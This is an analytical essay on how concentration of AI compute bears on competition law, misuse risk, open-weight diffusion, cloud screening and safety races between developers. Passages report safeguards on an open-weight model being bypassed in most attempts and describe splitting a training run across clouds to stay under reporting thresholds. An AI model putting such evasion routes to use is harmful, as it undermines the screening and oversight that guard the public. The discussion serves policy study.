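Google competes with Anthropic and also holds a stake in it. In the five-developer figures from before the lease, Google DeepMind had 25.8% and Anthropic 19.4%. If Google's stake is 15% and gives it no control, the stake adds 0.15 × 25.8 × 19.4, or about 75 points, to the concentration index. A merger would add about 1,000.

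If Google fully controlled Anthropic while owning only 15%, the modified HHI would rise by about 3,400 points, more than three times as much as in a merger. Google would keep all of its own profit but only 15% of Anthropic's, so it would gain from steering customers away from Anthropic even if Anthropic lost a lot of money as a result. After a merger, Google would keep all the profit from both companies and have less reason to do this.

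Anthropic's cloud-industry investors mainly hold stock with almost no votes, which is closer to the case without control. But Google also supplies much of Anthropic's compute, and neither formula includes the influence Google gains from doing so. Amazon's stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's in OpenAI add nothing in this example, because neither investor is among the five developers. The modified HHI covers stakes between competitors, but many of the important stakes in AI are between a supplier and its customer.

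### What authorities have found in cloud and AI

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of cloud services in July 2025. It measured shares by customer spending and found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of British spending on basic cloud infrastructure. Those two shares alone give an HHI between 1,800 and 3,200, above the 1,410 that Akimitsu calculates for the cloud worldwide. Fewer than 1% of customers switched supplier each year. The CMA concluded that competition was not working well and recommended that it consider, early in 2026, whether to investigate both companies under a newer law. That law lets the CMA set rules of conduct for companies with "strategic market status".

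In a January 2025 report, FTC staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, which together involved more than $20 billion of investment. The staff described the contracts but did not calculate concentration. The cloud companies had obtained a share of the developers' revenue, some consultation and control rights, and commitments from the developers to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about their competitors. They did not find that the partnerships broke the law.

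In November 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places duties on large platforms. It opened another into whether the law suits cloud computing. Neither service had met the law's numerical thresholds, which include 45 million monthly end users in the EU. Counting users is an awkward way to assess a cloud company that sells large amounts of capacity to a few thousand businesses.

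The OECD reviewed the whole supply chain for AI compute and found few suppliers at most levels, high barriers to entry, and a growing number of cross-holdings and investment partnerships. Its members had taken little enforcement action. This may continue, partly because companies can gain influence through partnerships, or by hiring a competitor's key staff, without reaching the size at which they must notify a merger. The OECD also says companies could collude as parts of the industry mature and their products become more alike.

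The authorities' work on control is closer to what a measure of compute needs. British merger law recognises different degrees of control. The lowest is "material influence" over a company's policy. In March 2025, the CMA decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained full practical control. Part of the evidence against full control was that OpenAI had recently become less dependent on Microsoft for compute. So the CMA has treated the supply of compute as a source of control over a developer, separate from votes and shares.

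### Does concentration show market power?

The case for squaring shares comes from a simple economic model in which companies sell identical products and compete by choosing how much to produce. In that model,

average profit margin = HHI ÷ (10,000 × price elasticity)

where the average gives larger sellers more weight, and the price elasticity is the percentage of sales lost for each 1% rise in price. With an HHI of 2,220 and an elasticity of 2, the average margin is about 11%. AI models aren't identical, and cloud companies negotiate many prices separately, so the formula is at best a rough guide for either market.

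Many economists object to inferring market power from concentration at all, and Akimitsu summarises their arguments. Berry and colleagues warned in 2019 against reviving the old practice of inferring market power from an industry's structure. Shapiro pointed out the same year that concentration can rise because efficient companies win customers, which is how competition should work. National figures may also not match any real market. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that national concentration in the United States rose between 1990 and 2014 while local concentration fell. Benkard and colleagues defined markets narrowly, as a competition authority would, and found that the median HHI fell between 1994 and 2019.

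Akimitsu answers that each step in the AI supply chain is already a narrow market, because buyers have few or no substitutes for what it supplies. This is convincing for ASML's chip-printing machines but less so for cloud services, which include much besides AI compute.

A more general defence is that authorities use concentration to decide where to look, not to settle cases. Wohlleben says the American agencies use the presumption both to build a case in court and as an initial screen for mergers that need more scrutiny. False alarms are acceptable in a screen if a closer look takes little effort. An alarm over the Colossus 1 lease would be useful, since it is worth asking how long the lease lasts and who can end it.

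Not all of the economists' objections apply to security. Whether a company won its share through better products or by buying its rivals matters little, because its chips can do the same work either way. The objection about market boundaries applies in full. A security screen also has to detect dangerous increases in capability, and it will miss some of them if it relies on the HHI, which can fall when a developer buys 300,000 new chips.

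### Using the method for security

Some less familiar parts of merger law suit compute better than the HHI. The 2023 guidelines let the agencies count significant competitors instead of calculating an index, and suggest doing so when shares are hard to measure or when the main competitors are much larger than the rest. Both conditions are common in AI. A count of developers with enough compute for a dangerous task would work similarly, except that the task would set the minimum size.

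Under the 1982 American guidelines, the Department of Justice was also likely to challenge the purchase of even a company with a 1% share if the buyer had at least 35% of the market and was about twice as large as its nearest competitor. The agencies dropped this rule in 1992. It would not have applied to OpenAI at the end of 2025, when OpenAI had 28% of the five developers' compute and only a small lead over Google DeepMind.

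Merger law also has a method for assessing suppliers that compete with their own customers. According to the Congressional Research Service, analysts ask whether such a supplier can cut off a rival and whether it would gain by doing so. It would lose the rival's payments but might win some of the rival's business. If SpaceX ended Anthropic's leases, it would give up about $37 billion a year once all the leased capacity is delivered. That is a strong financial reason to keep the leases, unless the chips would be worth more to SpaceX for its own models. The same reasoning helps judge how likely a cloud company is to stop a customer's dangerous project, though fear of a catastrophe could matter more to the company than lost rent.

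The definition of harm is harder to adapt. The American guidelines cover quality, investment and innovation as well as price, but they still define harm as a loss to customers or suppliers. The victims of a pathogen designed with AI may never have bought anything from the developer. A merger that raised prices and left fewer companies able to build a dangerous model would be harmful under competition law, but it might improve security.

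The method also largely leaves out states. An authority treats Google, Microsoft and Amazon as separate competitors, although one government could give orders to all three. Measured by country, the HHI of AI compute is at least 5,280, but this concentration did not come from mergers, and merger authorities cannot reduce it. Akimitsu adds that the most concentrated parts of the supply chain are often under foreign or state control, beyond the reach of domestic competition law.

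The American agencies justify the thresholds of 1,800 and 100 by the law and by their experience of how mergers affect competition, and no one chose them with security in mind. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to derive security thresholds. The agencies' thresholds also apply only to mergers, while developers gain most of their compute by buying or renting chips. According to EUbusiness, the EU's new guidelines explain when member states may intervene to protect legitimate public interests in a merger that raises no competition problem. EU law already counts public security among those interests, so a government could act on a merger's security effects whatever its HHI.

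## Does concentration make misuse of AI less likely?

If only a few companies can build a dangerous model, there are fewer chances for one of them to misuse it. This protection is temporary because someone usually publishes the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of a comparable model within about three to ten months, though estimates vary with the test used. Anyone with a few suitable chips can then run that model.

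### The case for fewer actors

Suppose n actors have enough compute for a dangerous task, and each misuses AI in a given year with probability p. If they act independently, the chance of at least one misuse is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n refrain. With p at 1%, the result is 4.9% for five actors and 39.5% for fifty.

Real actors differ in how likely they are to misuse AI. If four actors each have a 1% chance of misusing it and a fifth has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one does is 23%, compared with 18% for twenty actors at 1% each. Excluding one reckless actor can therefore reduce the risk more than halving the number of careful ones.

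Assuming that developers fail independently tends to exaggerate the benefit of having fewer of them. If every developer relies on the same flawed safeguard, they will fail together. In the extreme case where either all of them fail or none does, the chance of misuse is 1% no matter how many developers there are.

People with good intentions can still cause harm. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want the common good and can each take some step that affects everyone. Each person estimates the step's value, with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single person wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. With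 four people, at least one does so about 50% of the time.

Publishing a model's weights is a step of this kind, because one developer can take it for everyone and nobody can undo it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected security teams because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that by September the Chinese developer Z.ai had released a model with strong abilities of the same kind. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Honest disagreement may not fully explain the developers' different choices, since a release also brings publicity and customers.

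The unilateralist's curse also depends on independent errors. Developers who rely on the same safety tests will tend to make the same mistakes, so each additional developer raises the risk by less. Developers can correct for the curse by being more cautious. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two people should act only if their estimate of the action's value is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1.

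Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the objection that many valuable acts in history were unilateral. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this objection its main argument. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. A good average record is also weak reassurance about catastrophic risk, because one failure could outweigh many successes.

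### Counting capable actors

The n in the formula is a number of capable actors, and calculating it requires a stated task. For a training run,

chips needed = total operations ÷ (seconds × chip speed × fraction of that speed achieved)

An H100 is rated at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a developer achieves 40% of that, a run of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days needs about 325,000 H100s. The 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 could therefore supply at most 49 actors doing such runs at once.

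The true number was lower than 49 because chips are not divided equally among owners. The seven largest known owners each had more than 325,000 H100e. All the other owners together had 4.3 million, enough for at most 13 more owners to have that many, so between 7 and 20 owners had enough chips.

These counts are sensitive to the assumptions. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a run of 10²⁶ operations would need 60,000 H100s for 90 days. At that rate, a run ten times larger would need 600,000, which lowers the maximum from 49 to 26. An actor willing to wait a year instead of 90 days would need only 80,000, which raises the maximum from 49 to about 200.

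The HHI is a poor substitute for this count. In the three divisions below, an actor needs 2% of the world's compute to be capable, and p is 1%:

| Division of the world's compute | HHI | Capable actors | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten actors with 10% each | 1,000 | 10 | 9.6% |
| One with 30%, seventy with 1% each | 970 | 1 | 1.0% |
| One with 30%, twenty-eight with 2.5% each | 1,075 | 29 | 25.3% |

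The HHI is almost the same in all three, but the chance of misuse varies 25-fold. A merger can even raise both. If two of the actors with 1% each merged, the HHI would rise by 2 points and the world would have a second capable actor.

### The same task keeps getting cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a count of capable actors goes out of date. As chips and algorithms improve, a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it, which they call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better algorithms alone halved the compute needed about every nine months. The same budget also buys a better model (the performance effect), so the biggest spenders usually stay ahead.

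The second division in the table has one capable actor and seventy small ones. If the requirement halves every nine months and the world's stock triples every year, as it did in 2025, all seventy small actors become capable in a little over four months. Everyone's share stays the same and the HHI is still 970, but the chance of misuse rises from 1% to 51%.

The halving rate comes from image recognition, so it is only a rough guide to frontier models. More recent evidence suggests that access still spreads quickly. As of August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip were matching frontier performance within a year.

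Some dangerous tasks may never have needed much compute. Pilz and colleagues point out that specialised biology models can be small. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train. One H100 running at 40% of its rated speed could do that in three days, so no plausible degree of concentration would stop people from training such a model.

For general-purpose models, the largest spenders will probably discover a dangerous ability first, and they can use the time before it spreads to prepare defences. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview let security teams find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Defence is harder in biology, where a better model may not find a cure for something a weaker model helped design.

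### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago the best closed model had the same score as the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind on general ability. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, because the gap widens until the next open-weight release. These figures cover only public models, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

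The lag in cybersecurity seems to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that estimate for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the model 4 months behind on short tasks and almost 7 months behind on long simulated attacks. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. But *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government body CAISI, implies that the same model's lag is shorter in cybersecurity, at about 4 months, than in general ability, at about 6.

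Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train their models for public tests, so the longer estimates may better reflect how far open models lag in unfamiliar situations.

Open-weight developers can add safeguards, but users can remove them. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100% of attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others have had similar results with the previous version, GLM-5.2. It refused none of the cyberattack and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

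Running a model takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train it. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 cost $46, while a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 700 million H100-hours, or $1.4 billion at $2 an hour. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who can afford to run the model has access to its capabilities. For many tasks, that includes ordinary individuals.

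More concentration could reduce the number of developers able to release open-weight models. But Chinese companies, which make several of the leading ones, together owned only 5 to 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, depending on whether smuggled chips are counted. That share has been enough for them to stay within months of the frontier, although they can also rent chips abroad. Large owners of compute publish weights too. Amazon, the third-largest, released its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, and Raschka puts it about six months behind the frontier.

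Restricting one company's closed model doesn't help much if another company publishes a similar model. In June 2026, the US government imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026) notes that Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 while the industry was still reacting.

### Clouds as gatekeepers

Most developers rent their chips, so cloud companies could refuse dangerous customers. Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that cloud companies could feasibly check who their large customers are, recognise large training runs and estimate how much compute each uses. Billing records show how many chips a customer has and for how long. Power use and network traffic help distinguish training from other work.

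In research settings, software has identified with 95% accuracy which type of AI model a job was running. Heim and colleagues warn that real data centres are more varied, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. Customers can also disguise their work, though this usually slows it down.

A customer could also avoid detection by partly training a model on one cloud and then moving it to the next. If the customer divided a run of 10²⁷ operations equally between eleven cloud providers, each provider would run fewer than 10²⁶, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order. However, the customer would still need 325,000 H100s at a time to finish in 90 days, which a provider would notice if it monitored the rate of use as well as the total.

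Screening works better when there are few cloud providers, because a rejected customer has fewer places to try next. If each provider wrongly accepts a dangerous customer 10% of the time, independently of the others, a customer who tries them all has a 19% chance of getting in when there are two providers and a 65% chance when there are ten. A dominant provider also loses less business by being strict.

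A cloud provider's other incentives are worse, because it may own a frontier developer or depend on one for revenue, as Amazon does on Anthropic, and it could use safety checks as a pretext for cutting off a competitor. Heim and colleagues propose applying the checks to a provider's own AI division as well as to its customers, but somebody outside the company would have to enforce that.

US rules on screening cloud customers are limited. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have to report when foreign customers train large models that could help in cyberattacks, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025.

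In January 2025, BIS, the US agency responsible for export controls, issued guidance telling cloud providers to treat certain requests to train advanced models as warning signs. Faegre Drinker (2025) gives the example of a foreign company's American subsidiary that wants to receive the finished weights. The guidance was part of a broader rule on AI exports, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce that rule.

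BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has since loosened export policy by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips sold to China and Macau. Companies that can buy chips directly have less need for American cloud providers, so those providers have fewer chances to screen these companies.

Even perfect detection of large training runs would miss someone running a downloaded model on a few rented chips. Heim and colleagues found that cloud providers generally couldn't tell which model a customer was running without looking at the customer's code or data. Screening can delay the creation of a dangerous model, but it is much less useful against people who use one that already exists.

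### Theft, insiders and the large holders themselves

Concentration reduces the number of capable actors, but it may also make each one riskier. A state that wants to steal a frontier model can put all its effort into five companies instead of spreading it over fifty. Under the formula, fifty actors with a 1% risk each are together as dangerous as five with a 9.6% risk each, so reducing the number from fifty to five lowers the total risk only if each remaining actor's risk rises less than about tenfold.

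It is uncertain whether the increase would be that large. Big companies can spread the cost of strong security over more customers, and five companies are easier to inspect than fifty. But Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that cloud providers' standard protections were almost certainly inadequate against well-resourced attackers, such as state-backed hacking groups. A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training and needs only enough compute to run the model. Serving one model through several clouds, as Anthropic does, also gives thieves more places to steal it from.

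Merging companies doesn't necessarily reduce the risk from insiders. Suppose 5,000 people can copy the weights of some frontier model, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 4.9%, whether they work for one company or for five. If each person's chance stays the same, a merger lowers the total only by reducing the number of people with access.

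The large holders might also misuse AI themselves, and a company with more compute could do more damage. If the harm an actor could do were proportional to its compute, and p were the same for everyone, dividing the same compute among fewer actors would make disasters rarer but larger, leaving the expected harm unchanged. A count of capable actors therefore works best for tasks with a clear compute threshold, beyond which extra compute adds little to the harm. It works less well when a developer's leaders or a government misuse AI to take power.

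### A measure for misuse risk

The most useful measure is the number of actors able to carry out a specified task at a given date. An actor counts if it has enough compute to train a suitable model, or if it has obtained one and has enough compute to run it. Where possible, the count should weight each actor by how likely it is to misuse the model.

Recent events in cybersecurity show how quickly this number can change. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in ability it had recorded, from two closed models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Their developers could still monitor users and withdraw access. By September, people could download GLM-5.3, and the number had grown from a handful of companies to anyone with suitable hardware. Ownership of compute could not have changed fast enough to explain this.

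Compute concentration is still informative about the first stage, when it limits how many developers can reach a new ability and decide whether to publish it. It could also limit misuse that requires running a model on an enormous scale. Even a million long simulated attacks would cost $46 million at AISI's price. At $2 per H100-hour, $46 million would pay for about 11,000 H100s for 90 days, or less than 0.1% of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025.

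Concentration helps against most misuse mainly by delaying when a dangerous ability becomes widely available. How useful the delay is depends on the threat. Six months may be enough to fix many software flaws, but it is very little time to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

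## Does concentration slow or speed a race between developers?

Racing means giving up safety for speed because rivals are close. Concentration usually slows a race if it leaves fewer developers or puts one of them well ahead. It can speed a race up if it leaves two hostile developers evenly matched, or if the one behind is strong enough that giving up safety might let it catch up.

Intense competition doesn't always lead to racing. Drug makers compete to reach the market first, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that regulators require extensive safety tests before anyone can sell a drug. AI developers have faced few such requirements. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may therefore lose ground to firms that prioritize speed.

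### Teams that trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s wins and builds the AI.
4. The AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

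A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ is how much ability matters compared with skimping on safety. If μ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains only as much as it would from raising its ability by a tenth of the possible range.

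The model then finds the safety levels at which no team could do better by changing its own. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a successful rival. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when

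s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Twice as many teams means half as much safety.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and it needs to skimp only enough to discourage the second. If Δ is the gap in capability between them, the winner's safety is

s = Δ ÷ e

again up to 1. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to draw level, which would give it a 20% chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth half of 40%, which is also 20%, so the second team has nothing to gain.

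In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses s = x ÷ (en − e + 1), so stronger teams are safer. The formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1:

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 | Two teams, μ = 10 | Five teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

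Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except in the middle row when μ is 10. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

In this model, disaster is always least likely when teams know no one's capability, including their own. At maximum enmity, it is also safer for teams to know only their own capability than to know everyone's, but this can reverse when enmity and μ are low. For example, with two teams and enmity and μ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if teams know everyone's capability and 78% if each team knows only its own.

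These percentages are useful for comparing races but not for predicting how a real one will go. The model has a single winner, a single test and a direct trade-off between safety and speed, whereas real developers release many AI systems, and some safety work also makes those systems more useful.

### Equal HHI, different races

When capabilities are known, the number of teams doesn't appear in the formula for the leader's safety. More teams are dangerous only because they make a narrow lead more likely: the average gap between the top two is μ ÷ (n + 1). The HHI doesn't measure this gap. Suppose enmity is 1 and each percentage point of the world's compute adds 0.02 to a developer's capability:

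| Division of compute | HHI | Leader's margin | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm with 40%, six with 10% each | 2,200 | 30 points | 0.6 |
| Two firms with 33% each, thirty-four with 1% each | 2,212 | 0 points | 0 |

The 0.02 is arbitrary, but the tie gives a safety level of zero whatever number we choose. A competition authority would regard the two markets as equally concentrated.

A lead in compute is easier to interpret as time. If a rival's compute triples every year, a leader with four times as much compute is about 15 months ahead. At the end of 2025, the leading developers were close to a tie by either of two measures. OpenAI used about 10% more compute than Google DeepMind (a difference of 160,000 H100e), and OpenAI's own compute was growing fast enough to add 10% in three or four weeks. If we count all the running compute that Google kept for itself, Google was ahead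 of OpenAI.

In Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), the White House economic official Ryan Baasch described at least five frontier labs whose models overtook each other every week on some benchmark. He called this a blessing and saw no concentration problem. He may be right for customers, but the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race cut safety most when the lead changes often.

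A lead in compute may not last as a lead in capability. Legal scholars writing for Lawfare argue that AI competition has no finish line, and that knowledge about AI leaks, so a developer that races ahead often speeds up its rivals. If they are right, losing a race is less dangerous and leading one is less reassuring than in a model with a single winner.

### When being behind is more dangerous than being level

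Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced the certain winner with a probability. If kᵢ is a state's capability minus its safety level, then

chance that state 1 wins = exp(m × k₁) ÷ [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

where m is the race's decisiveness. A state that is half a unit ahead wins 73% of the time if m is 2, and 99% of the time if m is 10. Skimping on safety buys less in an indecisive race, so the risk is usually lower.

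Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except when decisiveness is high. In one of their examples, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two at m = 6. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information therefore applies mainly to races in which a small lead decides the outcome.

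A wide margin still reduces the temptation to skimp on safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that choose between racing and a moratorium, and uses a similar formula for who wins. If racing while the other pauses multiplies a country's odds of winning by 2.7, a country that is level raises its chance from 50% to 73% by racing. A country far ahead raises its chance only from 95% to 98%, and one far behind from 5% to 12%.

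But a country that is far behind also has less to lose by taking risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study rival countries that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the countries are moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners while it is behind, and catching up reduces the shared risk.

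A simplified version shows why both conditions matter. Suppose the laggard will lose if it waits, and losing costs it e, where a disaster costs 1. If it deploys now, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d. Gambling is worthwhile when

e > d ÷ (w + d)

With a 10% chance of disaster and a 20% chance of winning, the laggard gambles if e is above one third. If its chance of winning is 2%, it gambles only if e is above 0.83.

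*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and their choices also depended on whether their opponent had just played safely. Governments and AI companies may behave differently from participants in a game, but the result is a reason to watch the second-placed developer as well as the size of the leader's margin.

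### Does the number of developers matter?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models identical developers that divide their compute between research, safety and customers. Each bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, but gets the full benefit of arriving early. A developer accepts a month's delay only if the delay lowers the accumulated danger by at least

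N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three developers the threshold is 8.3% a month. A common rule for all developers would accept the delay at 0.25%, because nobody could gain on a rival by refusing it.

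Gan applies this to the period in which AI advances from automating programming to surpassing top human experts:

| Arrangement | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

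Gan takes the 75% and 18-month assumptions from a published scenario and sets κ so that three developers race at that speed. If the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. Since the developers are identical, the model can't show what happens when one has a large lead.

In Gan's model, each additional developer brings its own compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) keeps the industry's total resources fixed, which is closer to a change in concentration alone. It still finds that dividing those resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, firms keep racing even though success has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda's explanation that a firm that stays out will still suffer if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may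 as well try to win. When there are few firms, giving each more resources can make them safer, because they can spend more on both safety and speed.

Competition can also make firms too slow. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that some firms wait to learn from their rivals' experiments, so fewer enter than would maximise the industry's profits. They also find that a first-mover advantage causes premature deployment, especially when the firms' technologies are similar.

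The best-known evidence on competition and innovation comes from other industries. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) compared British companies' patents with the profit margins in their industries, and found that innovation first rose with competition and then fell (an inverted U). In their explanation, companies level with their rivals innovate to get ahead, but a company that is behind has little reason to catch up if competition will take away the profits.

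On this evidence, a merger that turned a crowded industry into two evenly matched firms could speed up innovation. But Aghion and colleagues didn't measure racing. They counted patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and patents don't show whether a company skipped its safety tests. They also used low profit margins as a measure of competition, which may not match the HHI and is even less likely to match how far the leader is ahead in compute.

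### What developers do when rivals are close

Some developers' safety rules depend partly on their rivals. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause that year. The February 2026 revision commits Anthropic to delaying development if it believes that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

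The clauses about lowering safeguards depend more on the number of close rivals, since one careless developer is enough to trigger them. If each rival independently has a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 19% for four rivals and 64% for twenty. These clauses are evidence of what developers expect to do under pressure. It is harder to tell how often competition has changed a developer's decisions, because a company can shorten its tests without invoking any clause.

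Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public fits the idea that a leader can wait without falling behind. Few if any public models could match its cyberattack skills at the time. Later release decisions are harder to interpret because the government soon became involved, and a delay may now reflect its wishes more than the developer's lead. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. The Center for American Progress argues that President Trump has since taken control of releases through what amounts to a licensing system.

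The strongest public statements came on 12 September 2026, when the four biggest American labs endorsed slower development within a nine-hour span (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that any of the companies could have slowed down alone at any time. The companies' proposals relied on joint action and, to some extent, on regulation.

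Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. Each company commits to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model of a race, even if the audits made every developer spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%, because developers would also speed up.

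### The race between the United States and China

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If China's compute tripled every year, it would reach the current American total in about 21 months. Washington still worries about China despite this lead, which suggests that a large margin does not reliably reassure the leader.

Huamani and Chan write that the White House supports rapid development to keep the country's edge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that the administration and other critics of regulation cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. This argument is likely to be strongest where governments think that the first superintelligence will decide everything. Officials might then accept even a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

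The lead in capability is much smaller than the lead in compute, which explains part of this. In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models. Enmity and the stakes also affect how safe a leader feels. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, doubling both the gap and the enmity leaves safety unchanged.

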